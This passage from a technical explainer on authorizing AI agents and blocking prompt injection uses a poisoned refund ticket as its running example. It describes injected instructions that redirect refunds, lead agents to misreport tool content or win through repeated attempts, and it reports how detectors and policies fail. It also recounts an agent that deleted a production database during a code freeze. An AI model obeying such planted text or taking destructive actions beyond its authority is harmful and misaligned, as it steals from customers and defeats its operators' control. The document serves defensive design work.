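A client acting for a user should try this procedure, while one acting on its own authority may abandon the call. The server can take the call's arguments into account in the second step, so the shop could require a scope such as `refunds:over-100` for larger refunds. The token would then include a rough amount, but the shop would need a new scope for each band of amounts.

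The July revision clarified that clients should keep their earlier scopes during a step-up. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that this supports long tasks that need more privileges as they proceed. Ana doesn't have to approve the same scope twice, but the procedure only adds scopes and has no step for giving them back, so after a busy afternoon the agent may hold every permission that any ticket has required.

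A scope that Ana granted in the morning doesn't show that she is still watching in the afternoon. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post from a login software vendor, describes an agent that deletes a production database using an administrator's scope granted three hours earlier. OAuth has a separate standard for requiring a recent sign-in, but MCP hasn't adopted it. WorkOS recommends asking the user to approve the action in a browser and tying that approval to the user, the operation and a hash of its arguments. The agent then can't use approval for a $60 refund to issue a $900 one.

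Otsuka and colleagues describe an existing method for reaching a user who has closed the browser. The agent sends its request to the identity provider, which puts a prompt on the user's phone and issues a token once the user approves. They doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents.

### Calculating the effective limit

Attenuation is the rule that authority can only shrink, never grow, each time someone passes it on. It can be calculated as an intersection. An action is allowed only if the agent's permissions, the user's permissions and the task all allow it:

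- The agent may refund up to $500 on any order.
- Ana may refund up to $200 on any order.
- This task covers up to $60 on order 4471.

```text
effective authority = agent ∩ Ana ∩ task
order:   any ∩ any ∩ {4471}   = order 4471
amount:  min($500, $200, $60) = $60
```

The effective refund limit on that order is $60, so the agent can't carry out the hidden instruction to refund $900 or the subtler one to refund $190. If the calculation ignored the task, the limit would be $200 and the $190 refund would go through. If it considered only the agent's own authority, the limit would be $500.

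The calculation covers only the terms included in it. A $60 refund on order 4471 to a stranger's account still passes unless the intersection also restricts the destination. Six refunds of $60 each also pass, because each is within the limit. Stopping them requires a running total, which a signed token can't keep because its contents don't change after the server issues it.

In ordinary OAuth, an agent that wants a narrower token for a sub-agent has to ask the authorization server. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens let the holder narrow a token directly. The issuer of a macaroon signs an identifier with a secret key. To add a restriction, called a caveat, the holder signs the caveat's text, using the current signature as the key, and replaces the current signature with the new one before passing the macaroon on. The next holder can add more caveats but can't remove any, because it can't work out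 the earlier signature from the later one. The service that receives the macaroon recomputes the chain of signatures from the secret key and checks every caveat.

Every service that verifies a macaroon this way therefore needs the secret key, which is awkward when the services belong to different organisations. Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead, so a service needs only the issuer's public key to verify them. They express restrictions as small logical rules. The support agent could add "order 4471, at most $60" to either kind of token before handing it to a sub-agent. Such a restriction works only if the verifying service can interpret it, as Surapani and colleagues note of macaroons.

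### Following the refund through a sub-agent

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes keeping the calculation outside the agents altogether. A gateway holds a signed record of the session's authority, narrows it whenever one agent delegates to another and checks each proposed action against it. A scope has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and pairs of actions *X* that may not both occur in one session. Combining two scopes gives

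```text
S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

The permissions intersect, while the prohibitions accumulate. The gateway gives each new agent the combination of its delegator's scope and the scope of its own role. If the support agent's role includes stock levels but Ana has no access to them, stock levels drop out when the agent works for her. The refund might then pass down the chain like this:

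| | Ana | Support agent, acting for Ana | Refund sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Tickets, orders, customer list | Tickets, orders | Orders |
| Actions | Read, refund, send outside email | Read, refund, send outside email | Refund |
| Data | Customer, payment | Customer, payment | Payment |
| Prohibited pairs | None | Read with outside email | Read with outside email |

The support agent may read and send email, but not both in one session. The sub-agent inherits this prohibition, although it has no effect because the sub-agent can't send email.

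Each session also has budgets, which keep the running totals that tokens lack. They cover the depth of delegation, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains and computing use. A sub-agent inherits what its parent has already used, so creating a new one doesn't reset the count. If the shop allows one irreversible action per ticket, a second refund fails. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent with a budget of two transfers attempted three, and the gateway refused the third.

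Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never affect more resources than its parent. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach only resources that are in its scope and whose score fits within its remaining budget. Neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow from parent to child, so the set of reachable resources can't either. By default, the damage ceiling also falls by 30% at each hop, from 1 to 0.7 for the support agent and 0.49 for the sub-agent. Muruaga's sample score for a customer's personal record is 0.72, so neither agent would be able to reach it. A shop whose agent needs those records would have to choose a smaller reduction.

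Before the sub-agent's refund runs, the gateway checks six conditions:

1. The program making the request has a verified identity in the chain from Ana to the sub-agent.
2. The action is within the narrowed scope, forms no prohibited pair with earlier actions and fits the remaining budgets.
3. The request belongs to this task and policy version, so nobody can replay it from another session.
4. If the action's impact score exceeds a threshold, it has a single-use approval tied to its exact parameters.
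5. The store for audit records is reachable.
6. The action matches the intent that whoever started the session declared at the outset, which here could name order 4471 as the only permitted order.

A $60 refund on order 4471 passes. A $900 refund on the same order might also pass, because the scope contains no amounts and the design leaves other tools to check individual parameters. Only the fourth condition could stop the larger refund, because an approval for $60 would not match a request for $900, but this applies only if the shop sets the threshold low enough for refunds to need approval.

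Muruaga's results show the same weakness. On InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, the rules stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm. The attacks that got through were single actions within the agent's scope, which only a check on parameters could catch. Stopping data theft also depended on a complete list of prohibited pairs, since removing one pair let 39.9% of the thefts through.

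The narrowing worked as designed in 99 test chains of two to eight hops. In live tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions, the rules lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. An attacker can still succeed by splitting a theft across two sessions, because the gateway starts a new history for each session. The tests used synthetic benchmarks and attacks that Muruaga designed, so they are better evidence that the rules are logically sound than that they would stop a determined attacker.

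### Tokens carry scopes, not tasks

Computing the intersection requires three limits, and the shop has only two in a form software can use. The agent's $500 limit is in its registry entry, and Ana's $200 limit is in her employee record. The $60 limit comes from the circumstances of one complaint, and Ana's message was only a request to resolve the ticket.

Surapani and colleagues' criticism of `email.send` applies to OAuth scopes generally. A scope doesn't specify recipients or contents, limit how many times the agent may use the permission, or end the permission when the task ends. A user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, and the model works out the operations. In the refund case, the token contains `refunds:create`, but no token contains the $60 limit. If the payment system looks up Ana's record, the real limit is $200.

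Expiry doesn't solve this, because a token expires after a set time, whether or not the task is finished. The agent may finish the ticket in two minutes and hold a valid refund token for another hour. On a long task, the token may expire halfway through, and the agent must then get a new one without any record of what the old one was for.

Rich authorization requests can carry the $60 limit, but something still has to set it. The model has the ticket and order details needed to do so, but the ticket also contains the attacker's instructions, and text that makes the model refund $900 can also make it request a $900 limit first. Surapani and colleagues identify the same circularity in policies that depend on attributes such as a task's purpose. If no trusted component can supply those attributes, the policy either refuses too much or relies on attributes "produced by the very model it governs".

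Setting the limit earlier doesn't fully solve this problem. A model that sees only Ana's message can't be manipulated by the ticket, but it also doesn't have the order's $60 price. By the time it has read enough to find the price, it may already be following the attacker's instructions.

### Who should write the limit

Surapani and colleagues review PAuth, a proposal that divides a natural-language request into parts and derives a precise set of permissions for each. They warn that the division can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may result in a part broader than the user intended.

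In a second proposal, the model can set limits but cannot loosen them on its own. Muruaga describes how Progent, a system for restricting agents' tool calls, now automatically applies any update that narrows a policy and requires explicit approval for any that widens it. Ana's agent could start with her $200 limit and reduce it to $60 after looking up the order. A poisoned ticket could not push the limit above $200, but it could persuade the model not to reduce it, and the $190 refund would go through. Progent's reported results suggest that automatically generated policies block attacks slightly less well than handwritten ones. With generated policies, 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 3.9% on another benchmark, compared with none under handwritten policies.

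The model can also be left out entirely. In Muruaga's design, the person or system that starts the session declares the intent beforehand, and the model can't alter it. This is quite practical for refunds. When Ana opens the ticket, ordinary software can read the order number from the ticket's record and the price from the order database. It can then request a token for at most $60, payable only to the account that paid, so the hidden text doesn't influence any of these values.

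This works because a form can capture the details of a refund for one order. It doesn't help if Ana asks the agent to make things right with a customer who has had three late deliveries, since no database field contains the appropriate amount. Surapani and colleagues would send high-risk actions such as payments back to the user for approval, and Ana could approve the exact sum and destination. But frequent requests bring back the problem of users approving them without reading. The shop would then have to set a lower fixed limit for unapproved refunds or accept $200 as the effective limit.

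## Checks on requests to the model and on its responses

A refund limit caps the damage after the hidden text has already influenced the model. The shop can also check what goes into the model and what comes out. Each check answers one of two questions, and it helps to keep them apart:

| | Whose message is it? | What does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | Did Ana send this, or did a stranger write it? | Does it look like an attack? |
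| Response from the model | Which model produced it, and may this reader see it? | Does it include personal data, secrets or harmful text? |

Software can answer the first question from logins, signatures and records of where text came from. Answering the second usually requires judging the wording, and such judgments are sometimes wrong.

### Binding a message to its sender

The shop's application authenticates Ana through the login service and authenticates itself to the service that runs the agent. The application should take her identity from the verified session and never from the text, since anyone can type "this is Ana's supervisor". *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a similar support agent in which every session belongs to a signed-in employee and the software identifies that employee from the login token.

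If messages pass through other software, the application can sign each one. The signature should cover the text, Ana's identifier, the session and a number that the application never reuses. The receiving service can then detect whether an intermediary has altered a message, moved it into someone else's session or sent it twice.

A signature shows that Ana sent a message, but she may not have written it. If she pastes a customer's email into the chat, the customer's words arrive under her name. The support ticket arrives as a tool result, with no signature. Stevens lists who can write to each source the agent reads. Anyone who can email support can write a ticket, any employee with edit access can change an internal document, and customers fill in some of the database columns. Stevens therefore treats every tool result as untrusted.

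### Marking untrusted text

When the software fetches a ticket, source marking signals to the model that a stranger may have written it. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the software wraps every tool response in the symbols « and », and the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything between them. This requires no retraining and no second model.

The model can still ignore the marks. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that researchers have tested source marking on benchmarks of known attacks, which can't show that no attack will succeed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that a text's style outweighs its label when the two conflict, which may explain why models ignore the marks.

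*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building the labels into the model. The application supplies the origin of each piece of text, and the model carries it through every layer and limits how far one source can influence another. A shop that rents a hosted model can't make this change, but it can use the labels outside the model, for instance to refuse tool calls whose arguments came from a ticket.

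Even a correct label doesn't show whether a text is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents' stored memories, also estimates that an agent that discards everything untrusted loses roughly 10% of its answers when 10% of the evidence that questions depend on is untrusted. Ana's agent would do much worse, because the complaint it has to resolve is untrusted text.

### Training the model to rank instructions

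Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, rank the system's instructions first, then the developer's, the user's and finally text from tools. They start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and go down the ranking. *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that source *i* would accept:

```text
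Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if the two sets overlap
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁         if they don't
```

The model thus ignores a lower-ranked instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the shop's instructions say that refunds may go only to the account that paid, the model ignores the ticket's request to pay another account. If they don't mention destinations, this rule alone gives the model no reason to reject the request. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the model treats tool results as information and doesn't follow new instructions in them. That rule is better for tickets, but the shop can't be sure which rule its model has learned, so it should state its prohibitions explicitly.

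Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, using a second model to generate attacks and a program to score the responses. The model's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to its responses rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat quality.

McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models upheld the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of conflicts with a user but only 69.6% of conflicts with a tool result. In conflicts with a tool result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B-A22B scored 5.4%. A detailed warning that tool output is untrusted raised the average from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2%, but made almost no difference to Qwen's score.

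The models protected private data better than the accuracy of their replies. When a tool result contained instructions to misreport its contents, they resisted in only 45.4% of cases. An attacker could plant such instructions in a ticket to make the agent misdescribe the complaint to Ana, who might then approve the refund herself.

### Filters that inspect content

Source marking and trained priority are meant to change how the model handles hostile text. A filter is separate from the model and blocks the text before it reaches the model or the reader.

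A pattern filter searches for strings of a known form, such as a card number or the opening line of a private key. It takes little compute, and an engineer can see why it flagged something, but it misses attacks whose wording matches none of its patterns. A content classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. It scores each text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as part of what it calls a "safety margin", which it made larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

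A classifier that examines only the response may lack the context to interpret it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one that examines the response together with the request. To save computing, a very lightweight check examines the protected model's internal activity on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its 2025 predecessor.

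Those classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well filters for poisoned tickets would work. Even within their own subject, their error rate varies with the requests they receive. The 2025 version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in one chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

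### Error rates on the text that agents read

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on tool results from two simulated agent benchmarks. One was AgentDojo. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and Liu planted attacks in its product names. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code. These are six of the detectors:

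| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
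| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. For the other three, Liu set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The share of tasks affected is higher than the share of results because one false alarm stops a whole task. PIGuard, for example, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

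A company choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which is nearly useless on AgentDojo at that threshold. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no overlap between the datasets he checked and the benchmarks. He concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly warns that when detectors have false-alarm rates below 1% on their own test sets, it is because the test data matches the training data.

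Other tests found the same spread. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless text, while a Deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text. A general-purpose model acting as judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the wording of its instructions. Suspicious vocabulary can also cause false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate of one classifier, Granite, rose from 1.77% to 10.62% when harmless prompts contained three trigger words instead of one. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous message" could set off such a filter.

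### A million messages a day

Suppose a company's agents handle a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

```text
attacks caught:   95% of 100      =    95
false alarms:      1% of 999,900  = 9,999
real attacks among all alarms:  95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%
```

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would soon learn to expect false alarms. Blocking flagged messages automatically would stop 95 attacks a day and miss five, but it would also block about 10,000 legitimate messages. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that harmless prompts dominate real traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a filter unusable.

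For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000. Running the filter on fewer messages is easier. If source labels show that all 100 attacks must be among 40,000 messages containing outsiders' text, the company can check only those. The filter then raises 399 false alarms and catches the same 95 attacks, so nearly one alarm in five is real.

Errors also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads ten tool results per task and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 9.6% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

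### Attackers who adapt

Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds, because a real attacker can revise a message until it works. Dongol cites research in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences, including source marking.

Models trained to prioritise some instructions over others also fail under such pressure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the largest GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by a user but 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed.

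Someone who can submit tickets for free can repeat an attack many times. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the perfect score on tool results in *IH-Benchmark*. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A perfect score on one fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will perform in another setting.

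Classifiers can resist attacks better when they cover a narrow subject. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Prompt injection is a broader problem because an attacker's goal can be almost any ordinary action.

### Streamed text

Chat software usually displays a reply while the model is still generating it. A filter that waits for the end either delays the reply or acts after the user has read it. A streaming filter judges each new piece of text using the request and the reply so far. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that because such filters can't see the rest of the reply, they stop harmless answers on sensitive subjects and miss some attacks. *NExT-Guard* (2026) found that two streaming filters tended to stop a response before anything unsafe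 had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues reduce such errors by averaging scores over neighbouring words, so that one odd word doesn't end the reply.

Checking whole sentences gives the filter more context. *SentGuard* (2026) holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the model continues to write, which hides most of the delay. The sentence-level filter in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. That may be enough for a long set of dangerous instructions, but a leaked password can fit in the first sentence. Tool calls avoid this problem because they don't need to run until they are complete, so the software can check the whole call first.

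### Whether this reader may see the answer

A data-loss filter searches responses for personal data and secrets. Card numbers are relatively easy to find because their last digit is a checksum, which rules out nine in ten random numbers of the same length. Names and street addresses have no such structure, so comparing the response with known values works better for them. The shop knows which customer Ana's ticket belongs to, so it can search the reply for any other customer's details.

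The filter must also take into account who will read the text. Ana is allowed to see the customer's order history, but if the agent emails its answer, the reader is whoever controls the recipient's address. Stevens concludes from test tickets that a reply without customer data can go out after an employee approves it, while a reply with account data should remain a draft for the employee to send.

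An answer that combines several records is harder to check. Suppose managers also use the shop's agent, so its credential can open staff files that Ana can't. Ana asks why parcels are late. The agent reads some tickets, the warehouse roster and a leave record, and replies that the night supervisor is on medical leave until March. The reply contains no number for a pattern filter to find and doesn't repeat the record's wording.

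The best remedy is to fetch every record with a token that carries Ana's permissions, so the leave record never opens. If the agent has to use its own access, software outside the model can log which records it read and release the answer only to people who could open all of them:

```text
tickets:        support staff, managers
roster:         support staff, warehouse staff, managers
leave record:   managers
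reply:          managers only
```

Under this rule, the software doesn't show Ana the reply. It would also withhold a reply that didn't use the leave record, because it can't determine which records influenced the model's words.

The rule is too permissive in another case. A temporary colleague of Ana's may open any single order but not the customer list. He asks the agent for a table of everyone who ordered this year, with addresses. Each order passes the check, but together they reveal the customer list. To prevent this, the shop would have to limit how many records he can use over several days, since he could ask for the table in pieces. But a colleague tracing a faulty product may have a good reason to see hundreds of orders. Surapani and colleagues list such limits, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents.

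### Which model answered

Many companies reach models through a gateway, a shared intermediary that chooses a provider for each request. The operator could substitute a cheaper model or alter the response. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, cite a study of 428 such intermediaries that found malicious code inserted into tool calls on their way back from the model. An intermediary able to do that could also change the account in a refund. Their design works as follows:

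1. The client lists the providers and models it accepts, and the failures that justify switching from one to another.
2. The routing program runs in isolated hardware, which proves to the client which program it is running. The gateway's operator handles only encrypted messages.
3. The program calls a model that both the client's and the operator's rules allow, and streams the response back.
4. At the end it signs a record of the request, every model it tried, the expected charge and a digest of the complete response.
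5. The client computes the digest of what it received and compares it with the record.

In a test with one request at a time, this added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time of an ordinary gateway. The client can display text as it arrives, but it should verify the record before doing anything irreversible, such as paying a refund. The proof covers the route to the provider, but Wang and Tian state that a model's name in a request doesn't establish which model the provider ran.

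### The poisoned ticket at each check

Ana's message passes because it is genuine and harmless. The ticket arrives labelled as written by an outsider. A detector suited to tool results has a good chance of catching the hidden text if it resembles known attacks, and a well-trained model may ignore whatever the detector misses.

If both fail, the model returns two tool calls. The one that emails the customer list is easier to catch if the data-loss filter scans tool calls as well as prose and the call contains the addresses. If the call only names a file to attach, the model's output may not contain any customer addresses.

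The $900 refund call contains an order number, an amount and the attacker's own account number, none of which is a secret the filter should protect. The $190 version looks even more ordinary, and these filters don't read the payment records that would expose it.

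## Checks on tool calls

A check on the refund call can look up the payment records that input and output filters don't consult. It runs after the model has proposed the call and before the payment system receives it. For Surapani and colleagues, a tool call is any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. So reading the customer list needs a check, as does paying a refund.

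A tool call is also easier to check than the prose around it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and that each call has a fixed structure consisting of a tool name and arguments of known types. A program can compare an amount of 900 with a limit of 200 without interpreting any language, so the ticket's wording doesn't affect the result.

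Surapani and colleagues criticise three weaker arrangements. Some companies approve a whole tool or account before the task starts, when nobody knows which calls the agent will make. Others shorten the list of tools shown to the model but don't limit what each remaining tool can do. A third group only logs calls after they run, which helps an investigation but doesn't reverse a payment.

### One decision from start to finish

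When the refund call arrives, the enforcement point holds it while the decision point works through these steps:

1. **Authenticate the caller.** The check verifies the agent's credential and confirms that nobody has revoked it.
2. **Resolve the user.** It takes Ana's identity from the token, never from the call's arguments, because the model wrote those.
3. **Match the tool and the role.** It confirms that this agent may use the refund tool for someone in Ana's role.
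4. **Check the arguments.** It compares the order, amount and destination with the shop's own records.
5. **Apply rate limits.** It counts how many refunds the agent has made recently.
6. **Decide.** It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

Later steps depend on earlier ones, since the check can't look up Ana's limit until it has identified the request as hers. The third step determines only whether the agent may make refunds at all. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse to determine more than that, because what a "support assistant" should be able to do depends on the customer and the state of the ticket.

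In the fourth step, the model supplies the order number and the amount, but the check has to look up the price itself. If the model supplied the price as well, a poisoned ticket could make it supply a price of $900 for a $60 order.

The fifth step can fail when calls arrive together. If the limit allows one more refund and two calls read the counter at the same moment, both will pass. The check should therefore reserve a place in the count as part of the decision and release it if the refund fails.

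If the order database is down, the check can't complete the fourth step and should refuse the call. It should also refuse any call that no rule covers. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, makes a deny-by-default check like this the first control for a sample operations agent.

### A policy for refunds

The shop could write its refund policy like this:

```text
REFUNDS
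Allow a refund only if:
  1. the agent is support-agent and the user works in support
  2. the order is the one on the ticket the user has open
  3. the amount is above $0 and within the user's refund limit
  4. the amount is no more than the customer paid,
     minus any earlier refunds on the order
  5. the money goes back to the account that paid
  6. the agent has made fewer than 30 refunds in the past hour
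If the amount is above $100, also ask the user first.
Refuse everything else.
```

Order 4471 cost $60, and Ana's limit is $200. The policy gives these results for the refund the customer is owed and for the two versions of the attack:

| Condition | $60 to the account that paid | $900 to the attacker | $190 to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent and role | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Order on the ticket | Pass | Pass | Pass |
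| 3. Ana's limit | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4. Amount paid | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5. Destination | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 6. Hourly count | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The fourth condition also stops a series of $60 refunds, because the first refund leaves nothing to refund on the order. But no condition can establish that the customer deserves the money. Someone who falsely reports a broken lamp will get $60 back if the model accepts the claim.

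When Progent refuses a tool call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error that explains the refusal. Shi and colleagues use the error by default and add a reminder of the user's original task. An agent blocked from sending $900 to a stranger can then still make the $60 refund.

### Cedar and Rego

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, and Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent (OPA), let a company write such rules in a form that software can evaluate. In Cedar, the fifth condition could be:

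```text
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context.destination == resource.paidFrom
};
```

Here `principal` covers any caller, `resource` is the order, and `context` holds the details of the call. In Cedar, one matching `forbid` rule overrides all `permit` rules, so a `permit` rule added later for supervisors can't accidentally allow refunds to strangers. Cedar also refuses any request that no rule permits.

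Rego is more flexible than Cedar because its policies can return any structured answer, such as "ask" with a reason attached, while Cedar returns only allow or deny. A shop that uses Cedar would have to check separately whether the agent may make the refund and whether it may do so without approval. With Rego, however, the policy author has to write the default refusal. If it is missing, some calls will produce no answer, and the enforcement point must treat that as a refusal.

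Neither language remembers earlier calls, so the enforcement point has to supply the hourly count along with the order's details.

Checking tool calls against policy rules takes little computing time. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that was in public preview in April 2026, sits between an MCP client and its tool servers and accepts rules written in Cedar, Rego or the simpler YAML format. In Microsoft's own benchmarks, evaluating a typical set of rules added less than a millisecond per call. Most of the effort is staff time spent writing rules for every tool and updating them when the business changes.

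A deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same call. An attacker can't persuade it to make an exception, and a tester can reproduce its mistakes. But it repeats those mistakes until someone corrects the rule. If a shop's rule doesn't require refunds to go to the account that paid, every redirected refund that is small enough will pass. Adding that requirement also blocks some legitimate refunds, for example when a customer has closed the account.

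Microsoft's announcement doesn't show how much the toolkit helps, because it gives results of its 60-prompt test only for an agent without the toolkit.

### A deleted database

A rule can protect a resource only if it can identify that resource in the call. A coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, once deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) attributes the deletion to the agent having access to the database and becoming confused by empty inputs. This account involves no attacker and no stolen password, so the agent would have passed every identity check.

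A rule against deleting production data during a freeze can be hard to enforce. The refund tool has a separate field for the amount, but a database tool often takes a whole query as a single block of text. Searching that text for `DELETE` would miss `DROP`, which removes an entire table, and an `UPDATE` that blanks every row.

The company could use software that parses the query before it runs, or replace the general tool with several narrow ones such as "look up a customer". The most reliable protection is probably to give the agent a read-only account on the production database, so that the database rejects the deletion however the query is written.

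### A judge that reads plain language

Some rules are hard to express as comparisons between fields. One example is that the agent should delete only what the user asked it to delete. In November 2026 Google publicised a preview of semantic governance policies, which use a language model as the judge. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process:

1. The agent's model returns a response that proposes a tool call.
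2. Google's gateway intercepts the response and uses the agent's identity to find the rules for that agent.
3. It sends the judge those rules, the user's prompt, the conversation history, the list of tools and the proposed call.
4. The judge decides whether the call fits the user's request and whether it complies with the rules. The call must pass both tests.
5. If the call fails either test, a denial message takes its place in the response, so the agent never receives the call.

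A compliance officer can write the rules without a programmer. One of Google's examples is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." The check that compares a tool call with the user's request is on by default and requires no rules.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's one rule is to keep unreleased results inside the company, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the controller but refuses one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge refuses the deletion because the user never asked for it. A Cedar rule could ban all deletions, but the finance team sometimes needs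 them.

The judge takes much more computation to run than a rule. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample log entry in which the judge used 1,859 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to approve one refund, and 1,816 of them were input. Because the input includes the conversation history, later checks in a long task are likely to use more tokens. The judge also can't evaluate streamed responses, so the agent has to wait for each complete response from its model.

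Its errors are also less predictable. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. Google recommends starting in dry-run mode, which logs each verdict without blocking anything, but its setup guide gives no error rate.

The judge has access to the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, but not the shop's database. It can therefore compare a refund with the order's price only if that price has already come up. If the conversation includes the poisoned ticket, the judge also reads the attacker's text and could be misled by it, as the agent was.

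Vague requests make it harder for the judge to check a tool call against the user's intent. Google Cloud illustrates the risk with a user who asks an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". One email contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address. Google Cloud shows the judge working on an easier case, in which the user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email. Ana's request to resolve the ticket is closer to the vague one. A refund is a normal way to resolve a ticket, so the judge would have to detect that the destination is wrong.

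The shop should use ordinary rules to check amounts and destinations, because they do arithmetic reliably, and use a judge for questions that its records can't answer. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar division for risk scores. A score can determine whether an otherwise permitted call needs approval, but it shouldn't replace a fixed rule where the company allows no exceptions.

### Progent and policies written by a model

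Progent uses a language model to write rules and ordinary software to enforce them. Its rules cover tool names and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside content.

The agent may learn something during the task that calls for a new policy. The model first decides whether an update is needed, without seeing the result of the latest tool call. If it decides that one is, it reads the result and proposes new rules. A program called an SMT solver, which can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

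```text
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

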